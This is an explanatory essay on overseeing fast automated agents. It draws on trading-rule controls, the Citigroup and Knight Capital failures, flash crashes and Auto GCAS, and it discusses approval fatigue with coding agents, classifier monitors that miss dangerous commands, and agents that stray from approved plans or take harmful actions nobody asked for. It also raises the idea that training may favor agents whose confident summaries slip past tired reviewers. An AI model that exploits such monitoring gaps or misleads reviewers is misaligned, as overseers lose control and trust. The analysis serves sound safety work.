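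| False-alarm rate | Faults caught | False alerts a day | Alerts that are real | Average time between missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 288 | 1% | 35 days |
| 0.1% | 94% | 29 | 9% | 6 days |
| 0.01% | 82% | 3 | 45% | 2 days |

The strictest setting misses far more faults than the loosest one, but it may still be the safest of the three because a person can take five alerts a day seriously. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how often the overseer actually checks, which a firm would have to measure.

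Waiting for a second alert can help if faults last several seconds. If the detector's errors were independent from one second to the next, requiring two alerts in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% while still catching 98% of faults. But the errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused an error in one second is often still there in the next. Waiting also delays every warning by a second, during which a fast agent may take thousands of actions.

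### Five seconds as real time

Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union to monitor all their algorithmic trading live for signs of disorder during the hours in which they send orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must either the firm's risk managers or an independent risk control function. The independent staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. This is a sensible answer to complacency, since the person who built or runs an algorithm has the most reason to trust it. Regulators and exchanges must also be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

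The monitoring system has to produce an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017), a related regulation for trading venues, explains that alerts must come "as close to instantaneously as technically possible" to be effective, and sets five seconds as the maximum. People have no fixed deadline but must act "as soon as possible", allowing for reasonable efficiency and expense.

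If Coscia's program had repeated its 609-millisecond cycle without pause, it would have placed about 66 orders and cancelled 49 in the five seconds allowed for an alert. The table below adds another 2.72 seconds for a trader who responds as quickly as the average driver in the takeover studies.

| Messages sent | Before the alert (5 s) | Before the trader's first action (7.72 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 a second (Coscia's program) | 115 | 177 |
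| 1,000 a second | 5,000 | 7,720 |
| 100,000 a second | 500,000 | 772,000 |

So the rule cannot let a person judge or prevent single orders. It makes sense for patterns that build up over many seconds or minutes, such as an algorithm that keeps buying when it should have stopped. Citadel lost $1,200 a second trading against Coscia, so at that rate it would have lost $6,000 before a five-second alert arrived, which is still better than learning about the loss at the end of the day. For damage done within the five seconds, the same regulation relies on automatic order limits and a kill function.

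Under the rules on market manipulation, firms must run an automated surveillance system to detect it and review at least once a year how well that system limits false alerts and missed cases.

### Agents that write faster than people read

An agent built on a language model produces its plans, commands and code as text, which an overseer can keep up with only if the model writes slowly enough. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. A model therefore writes faster than the average adult reads when it produces more than about 5.3 tokens a second.

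Commercial models commonly produce 50 to 200 tokens a second, and some run much faster on specialized chips. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, 19 times as fast as a person reads. Someone watching four agents at that speed could read about 1.3% of their output. Four is a realistic number. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who opens three or four parallel sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and will "just check in when I need to."

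These ratios are upper estimates for a given speed, because agents stop writing while they wait for programs to run. But 238 words a minute is a reading rate for ordinary prose, and checking whether code is correct takes much longer.

Instead of reading along, users usually rely on approval requests, in which the agent stops before an action and asks for permission. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% in *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

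A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the one Mackworth found, but it starts from a far lower level.

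Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both checks in sequence would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

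Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Both are reasons to expect people to review somewhat better in real work, though perhaps not much better. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The programmer Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

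Independent research finds similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of those, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about the risk clearly doesn't prevent careless approval, but it probably doesn't cause it either, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

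Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that showing people a permission request does not ensure that they understand it.

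Many experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases).

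Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of interruptions how many problems users missed. The length of a turn also matters. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. An agent writing throughout that time at 100 tokens a second would produce 14 minutes of reading. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, and at the same rate 45 minutes of writing would take 14 hours to read.

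### Fewer checkpoints, better chosen

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems make each other worse. Users have to pursue their own goal while monitoring the agent, with more material than they can read. So they take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The more they rely on the agent, the less they practice the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

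They add that the problem would get worse over time because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favor agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Several experiments support the claim that people monitor reliable automation badly, and the planted commands show the same weakness with current agents. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for a lasting loss of skill more on users' own accounts and on early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The training loop is a hypothesis about incentives, and they describe it as a potential one.

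Mitchell and colleagues think better tools, such as improved explanations and records, would help with this problem but not solve it. They argue that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely study them closely, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or make an unqualified person qualified. They also propose changes to the work: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and overseers who gain nothing from approving.

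A more promising approach is to ask people less often, and about things they can judge. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Some of those users must have changed their minds rather than spotted a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval systems of current products and concludes that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give the user the most information, while most requests show a raw command on a single line.

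Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions in batches and reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment, so their dispute with this reply is narrower than their title suggests. One remaining issue is that an agent may depart from the plan the user approved, and developers who assume the agent will follow the plan won't notice. Another is who chooses the checkpoints. If a classifier decides which actions are risky enough to show a person, the person is again answering alerts, with the same problem of rare faults and false alarms, and never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier misses.

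Checkpoints have an advantage over every other kind of live watching because the agent waits for the overseer. A coding agent that stops before deleting a database can stay stopped overnight, so the overseer can take as long as they need. A car moving at 100 kilometers an hour or a program with orders in a moving market can't wait like that.

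## Setting limits and stops before the agent runs

When an agent can't wait for people to make a decision, they can make it before the agent starts. A trading firm can spend weeks deciding how large an order its software may send, and a machine can then check each order against that limit in microseconds.

### What a delay costs

How much this helps depends on exposure, the number of actions an agent takes between the start of a fault and the moment it stops:

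E = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Here r is the number of actions per second, t₁ is the time to detect the fault, t₂ the time to decide what to do, and t₃ the time for the stop to take effect. The table applies the formula to an agent that sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth at most $10,000.

| Who stops the agent | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Orders sent | Greatest total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
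| A person who thinks it over | 5 s | 30 s | 0.5 s | 35,500 | $355 million |
| A person with orders to stop at any alert | 5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 6,500 | $65 million |
| A machine that checks a running total | 0.01 s | 0 | 0.005 s | 15 | $150,000 |

The five seconds are the longest alert delay that EU trading rules allow, and the other times are illustrative. Most of the exposure in the first row builds up while people are thinking, which they can do in advance.

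The formula can also be used to set a limit on the agent's speed. If the firm can accept $1 million of faulty orders and wants to keep the 30 seconds for a person to think, the agent can send at most about $28,000 of orders a second, which is fewer than three orders at the maximum size. That might be too slow for the agent to be useful. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, so an agent that speeds up as it fails will do more damage than the formula predicts.

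### Limits in EU trading rules

The European Commission's Regulation 2017/589, which contains the five-second rule, also requires firms to run automatic checks on their orders before sending them to an exchange. The table lists the main controls and how each would have affected Coscia's oil program.

| Control | What the machine does | Effect on Coscia's program |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced outside a set range | Probably none, since the prices were within cents of the market |
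| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth more than a set sum | Blocks the 122-lot sell order if the limit is below $14.1 million |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for more than a set quantity | Blocks the same order if the limit is below 122 lots |
| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations | Takes effect if the limit is below about 23 a second |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of runs | With a limit of 50 runs, stops the program after about 30 seconds of continuous trading |

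Firms need limits on both value and volume. A value limit could let through an order for a million shares at one cent each, which is worth only $10,000, but a volume limit would catch it. Unlike the other controls, the throttle returns the decision to a person. A strategy it disables stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

These controls are much better at catching accidents than deception, because an order with a plausible size and price passes all of them, whatever its purpose.

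The regulation also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so it can stop one faulty program without stopping the others. But a kill function can't undo trades. Killing Coscia's program 300 milliseconds into its cycle would still have left it holding 17,000 barrels of oil.

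### A basket worth $444 billion

A hard block is a limit that a trader can't override, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's London office had both on May 2, 2022, when one of its traders made a mistake that caused a flash crash in Nordic and other European shares.

According to the FCA, which fined Citigroup £27.8 million in 2024, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. The software built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the units by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

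A pop-up then showed the trader 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks that traders could easily click past. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed the remaining total as about $196 billion.

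The hard blocks had removed $248 billion by then, and later automatic checks suspended most of the rest. The execution algorithm also spread its selling over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it received, when the trader cancelled the basket almost 14 minutes after selling began. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

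The main hard block limited the wrong quantity, the size of each stock order. It stopped any order above $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order the trader had meant to place, so 349 orders just below the limit could have passed with a total value of nearly $700 billion. There was no hard block on the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, 69 times the intended trade, but the FCA concluded that even this loose limit would have stopped the whole basket. It would not have stopped a smaller mistake, such as a basket of $580 million. Citigroup's soft block for baskets above $100 million did go off, but it couldn't display the total because of the missing data.

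Another check suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review it again until after the crash.

People watching live added very little. The system produced 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but the desk responsible for them was covering for absent colleagues and did not pass them on. As the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem on a risk display, and another three and a half to find the basket and cancel it.

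ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses several of these failures. The briefing is guidance from the EU's securities markets authority and does not have the force of law. It says that a limit is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it or get around it by splitting an order. It recommends that firms check the original order, each of the smaller orders an algorithm makes from it, and their running total. Firms should also test their limits before use and after any major change or incident, and record how often each one is triggered.

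ESMA also recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. This would help only if the trader had to retype a detail that revealed the mistake. The Citigroup trader could easily have typed 58 million into the same wrong field again, but would almost certainly have noticed the mistake if asked to type the order's total value, $196 billion.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

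Knight Capital, an American broker, had a sensible limit in the right place, but nothing enforced it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who installed new order-routing software on seven servers but not the eighth. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. On August 1, 2012, orders with that marker reached the eighth server, which still had Power Peg, and switched it on. Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped when the customer's order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the server kept sending orders.

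Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

The main problem was that the account's $2 million limit was not enforced. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account as soon as the market opened, but the monitoring tool was not connected to the software that sent orders. The tool also gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the orders within a second.

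Knight spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept making 1,500 trades a second. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. A rule set in advance, such as "disconnect first, then investigate", would have let them look for the fault after trading had stopped.

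### A five-second pause

An exchange can stop trading across a whole market as well as stop a single firm's program. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. According to the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures on the S&P 500 stock index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

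That target is supposed to limit how fast the program sells, but it rises with trading volume. If volume jumps from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program may sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

The exchange's Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. This automatic control detects a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the last 6 points of the fall took 5 milliseconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could execute. An auction then set a new opening price, and the market rose more than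 40 points in the next three minutes.

The pause plausibly caused the recovery, though a single case can't prove it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. Prices could recover only when other buyers arrived, and the pause gave them time to do so. A committee that reviewed the crash thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

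The pause covered only the futures market. Some individual shares and funds kept falling afterwards, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. When agents trade in connected markets, stopping them in one can leave the others exposed.

### Writing a rule about time

Most of the trading limits above compare one number with one bound. A controller of a physical machine may need a rule about how a quantity behaves over time, because a brief deviation can be harmless if the controller corrects it soon enough. In 2004, the computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic, a way to write such rules so that a computer can check them.

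Suppose a controller holds a fusion plasma in position, and x is the plasma's drift from its target in centimeters. People decide that whenever the drift exceeds 5 centimeters, it must be back below 2 within 2 milliseconds. For excursions in the first 4 milliseconds, the rule is

G[0,4] ( x > 5 → F[0,2] x < 2 )

G means "at every moment in this interval", F means "at some moment in this interval", and the arrow means "if, then". The interval after F starts at the moment being checked.

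A computer can calculate both a pass-or-fail result and a margin. At time t, the margin is the larger of two numbers: 5 − x(t), which is positive if the drift is within bounds, and the highest value of 2 − x over the next 2 milliseconds, which is positive if the plasma recovers in time.

| Time (ms) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift x (cm) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
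| Margin (cm) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | | |

At 2 milliseconds the plasma is 7 centimeters off, so the first number is −2. By 4 milliseconds it is only 1 centimeter off, so the second number is 2 − 1 = 1, and the margin is 1. The margin for the whole trace is the smallest in the row, also 1 centimeter. The controller followed the rule, and measurement errors of less than 1 centimeter could not change this result. If the plasma had been 3 centimeters off at 4 milliseconds, the margin would have been −1 and the controller would have broken the rule.

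Although no one can watch a plasma move for 2 milliseconds, an overseer can track the margin and see that its smallest value in each minute has shrunk from 1 centimeter to 0.2 centimeters over an hour. But this rule can trigger a stop too late, because the computer may not be able to detect a failed recovery until the 2 milliseconds are over. To prevent the violation, the computer has to predict the drift or act on a stricter rule.

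### When pilots would have pulled up anyway

A stop must also trigger a safe action. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, for example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help someone who is disoriented or has passed out under heavy acceleration. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee who lost consciousness and survived because the system took over.

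The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked preventing crashes last among their aims. The first was to do no harm, which a NASA presentation defines as maneuvering only with reasonable certainty that it will not make things worse. The second was not to interfere with the pilot's mission. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, which removes its protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisances to the pilot above recovering the aircraft.

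*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes test flights that the developers used to find out what counts as a nuisance. Pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, so that the developers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. These tests measured nuisance by the time left before impact, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground.

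The results defined a time window that the developers called a nuisance budget. It starts when a pilot would no longer find an automatic recovery premature, and it ends at the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would clear the ground. For example, if a pilot would normally pull up 3 seconds before impact and the aircraft needs at least 1.5 seconds, the system has 1.5 seconds in which to act. Developers could use the same method to preset a limit for any fast agent, with experts marking the point at which they would have stepped in.

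Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the absence of false alarms. The pilots also valued a pair of arrows on their display that move together as a recovery approaches, and a maneuver that matched their own training. They are a small group of specialists, and their trust doesn't prove that the system works. The NASA presentation has more direct evidence, reporting that more than 40 evaluation pilots flew over 2,500 automatic recoveries during development.

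### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concentrates on what the overseer can do. Providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

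The article doesn't say how quickly an overseer must be able to do any of this. If the agent is fast, a stop button alone would meet the article's wording better than it would serve its purpose. Automatic limits can make up for this if the provider builds them in, but someone still has to understand them well enough to know when they have failed.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the postponed duties start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Many agents fall into neither group. ESMA points out that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use, so the trading regulation governs it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the technical standard for human oversight was still a working draft early that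 year. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways no one can trace.

### Unforeseen faults and harmful stops

The obvious objection to preset limits is that they catch only what someone foresaw. Knight had checks at several points before orders reached its router, but in its reviews it never considered that the router itself might malfunction. The SEC also found that Knight had drawn narrow lessons from earlier mistakes. After one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 by quoting prices based on test data, Knight made changes that addressed only that error.

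One reply is to limit results instead of causes. Knight did not need to foresee a forgotten function on an eighth server to decide that it should never hold $6 billion of unwanted positions. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it would also have worked, whatever the fault. Such limits are harder to design for an agent that handles many kinds of task, and the doubts of Gardhouse and colleagues about specifying triggers in advance apply most strongly there. Some harms are also hard to measure with a number. Coscia's program made two cents a barrel, and no reasonable limit on losses or positions would have stopped it.

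Stopping can also do harm. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that regulators thought electronic market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, might have deepened the 2010 crash by pulling out as prices fell. Each firm may have acted prudently, but together they left too few buyers. An agent that halts halfway through a pair of offsetting trades keeps the risk that the second trade would have removed. Switching off an aircraft's flight controller is worse than almost anything the controller might do.

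Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on how often it would be right. If an unnecessary stop costs C and a justified one prevents harm worth H, stopping pays when the probability of a real fault is greater than

C / (C + H)

With C at $20,000 and H at $1 million, the threshold is about 2%. The loosest detector setting in the earlier example should therefore not stop the agent by itself, since only 1% of its alerts were real, but the next setting, at 9%, should. For the F-16, C is large because a false recovery at low altitude could endanger the pilot, so the system has to wait until a crash is nearly certain.

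Designers can also lower C by making the stop gentler. A trading system can slow down first, then refuse orders that would enlarge its position, and cancel everything only if that fails. The E-mini pause was gentle because traders could still place orders during it. EU rules require trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to test their shutdown arrangements every year.

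## Recording fast behavior so that it can be judged later

Coscia's program could have stayed within any sensible preset limit, so the exchange had to use its own records to catch it. Reviewers have to find other unforeseen faults the same way. But they can judge only what was recorded, and people have to choose what to record before they know what they will need.

### What a record has to hold

A log is a list of timed entries that a machine writes as an agent runs. The table shows what a trading program's log needs to contain.

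| What to record | Example | What a reviewer can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The latest prices the program had received | Whether an order made sense given what the program had to go on |
| Actions | An order to sell 122 lots at 115.89 | What the program did |
| Rejected and failed actions | A cancellation that arrived too late | What else the program would have done |
| Internal state | Which cancellation rule applied | Why it acted |
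| Times | 257 milliseconds after the first order | Whether it acted before or after some other event |

The log should record the observations that reached the agent and when each one arrived. Suppose a price changes and the new price takes 3 milliseconds to reach a trading program. If the program places an order at the old price 2 milliseconds after the change, the order looks like a mistake in a log that holds only the exchange's prices.

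Recording every action is usually practical. An agent that acts 100,000 times a second, with 100 bytes recorded for each action, produces 288 gigabytes of records in an eight-hour day. Recording the agent's internal state can take far more space. If a learned agent has a million internal values of 4 bytes each, saving them all at every action would take 400 gigabytes a second. Engineers can instead save the state once a second and recompute the states in between later, but only if they can rerun the agent exactly.

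### Races whose losers leave no trace

Failed actions are easy to leave out of a record because they change nothing. When share-index futures move in Chicago, for example, the prices of related shares in London are briefly out of date. Fast traders rush to trade at the old prices, which economists call latency arbitrage, while the traders who offered those prices rush to cancel. An ordinary data feed lists only the messages that changed the order book, so it includes the winner's trade but not the attempts that came too late.

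Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used a fuller record that contained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. A failure was either an order that expired because the price was no longer available or a cancellation that the exchange rejected as too late.

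The average share among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Six firms accounted for 82% of wins and 87% of losses. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in the largest shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total prize at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, which is a long extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange. The results also depend on how close together two messages must be to count as simultaneous. With a window of up to 3 milliseconds, races accounted for 44% of volume instead of 22%.

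Failed attempts matter for other kinds of agent too. If an agent tries a forbidden command 50 times and a filter blocks it every time, a log of only completed commands would make the agent look well behaved.

### When two clocks disagree

Aquilina and colleagues could measure gaps of a few microseconds because a single clock stamped every message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network. The clock's position matters as well as its accuracy. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the edge slightly later than the first loser's. The exchange sometimes processes the later message first because messages pass from the edge through several computers working in parallel, which take slightly different times. Time stamps from the edge are therefore needed to tell who was faster, since those from the matching engine show only whose order the exchange handled first.

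Two exchanges timestamp events with different clocks. If each clock may be off by up to e in either direction, the gap between a timestamp from one exchange and a timestamp from the other may be off by up to 2e. A reviewer can be sure which event came first only if the timestamps are more than 2e apart.

The table below gives an example in which both clocks are accurate to within 100 microseconds. All times are in microseconds after 10:00:00.

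| Event | Stamp | Clock error | True time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls at exchange A | 100 | 60 slow | 160 |
| Agent sells at exchange B | 150 | 80 fast | 70 |

The agent sold 90 microseconds before the price fell and may have helped cause the fall. But the timestamps place the sale 50 microseconds after the fall, as if the agent may have been reacting to it, and nothing in the two logs would reveal the mistake.

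EU law limits how far these clocks can drift. Rules from 2017 required exchanges and the firms that trade on them to synchronize their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time, the world's standard. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, an exchange that took more than a millisecond to process a message had to keep its clock within 1 millisecond of the standard and record times to the millisecond. A faster exchange had to stay within 100 microseconds and record times to the microsecond. The clocks of two faster exchanges could therefore disagree by up to 200 microseconds, so even timestamps recorded to the microsecond had to be further apart than that to establish which event came first. That gap is 20 to 40 times the usual winning margin in a London race.

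*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (European Commission, 2025) replaced those rules. Its provisions on clocks have applied since March 2, 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The required accuracy still depends on the kind of trading. Trades that people agree by voice have different standards, because they take time to arrange and there are rarely many in one second. Exchanges and trading firms should also be able to document exactly where in their systems they apply time stamps, and show that this doesn't change. That helps with the problem Aquilina and colleagues found, because a reviewer who knows where each stamp is applied can at least tell what it measures.

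Article 13 of the European Commission's Regulation 2017/589 requires a trading firm's surveillance system to be able to "read, replay and analyse" order and transaction data afterwards, with timing precise enough and capacity large enough for fast trading. The system must produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if the process involves manual work. The rules on live monitoring allow only five seconds. Firms must also reconcile their logs with those of exchanges, brokers and others as soon as practicable, which may reveal a missing entry or wrong clock in either party's records.

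Article 13 requires the replay of orders and transactions. A firm could meet this requirement without recording what data its algorithm had received or which of the algorithm's rules had applied.

### 18,520 crashes and spikes

Records with fine time stamps have also exposed events that nobody had noticed. After the crash of May 2010, the data firm Nanex searched stock-market feeds and found that the prices of individual shares often jumped or collapsed within a fraction of a second. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012; later version 2013), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, counted 18,520 of these events in US shares between 2006 and 2011, or about 12 per trading day. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up, and falling by more than 0.8%, in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upward. One crash and one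 spike each took 25 milliseconds.

Johnson and colleagues argue that markets enter an all-machine regime at these speeds. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, as is common in slower price movements, with each doubling in size making events rarer by the same factor. The power law stopped fitting once they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They attribute the change to the absence of human traders, who can't notice and respond to a price movement that quickly.

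Their model explains why machines alone might produce more violent movements. Each of N traders looks at the last m price movements, recorded as up or down, and follows whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. The number of distinct strategies is 2^(m+1), and the behavior of the market depends on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) / N

If η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders, and their orders largely cancel out, so the typical price swing is roughly proportional to √N. If η is below 1, many traders share each strategy and act together, so swings grow in proportion to N. With 1,000 traders and m = 13, there are 16,384 strategies, and the model's formula gives a typical swing of about 31 units. With m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the swing is between 144 and 204 units. Johnson and colleagues associate η below 1 with fast programs, which have to be simple and can't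 consult a long history.

The main rival explanation is that one very large order, rather than a crowd of programs, moved the price. An exchange fills a very large sell order by matching it with buy orders at lower and lower prices. In the record of trades, this looks like a long run of falling prices within milliseconds, although a person may have sent the order. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, a single order moved the price enough to meet the 0.8% criterion. But their data had time stamps only to the second, so they had to space trades evenly within each second and count events of up to 2 seconds.

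Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame US market rules for mini flash crashes. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not the next-best prices. With an intermarket sweep order, a trader can take the best prices everywhere and then keep selling on one exchange at worse and worse prices, even if better ones remain elsewhere. In October 2008, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of which were marked as sweep orders. Golub and colleagues traced 68% of 5,140 mini flash crashes to such orders and could not classify 28%. They could trace the crashes to sweep orders only because the trade records included the type of order.

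Later studies with better data point to a shortage of willing buyers or sellers. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events among 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, of which 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day in January. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began, and the largest price jumps tended to follow relatively little trading. They conclude that cancelled orders leave holes in the order book, so even a modest order can move the price a long way. Either people or programs could cause this.

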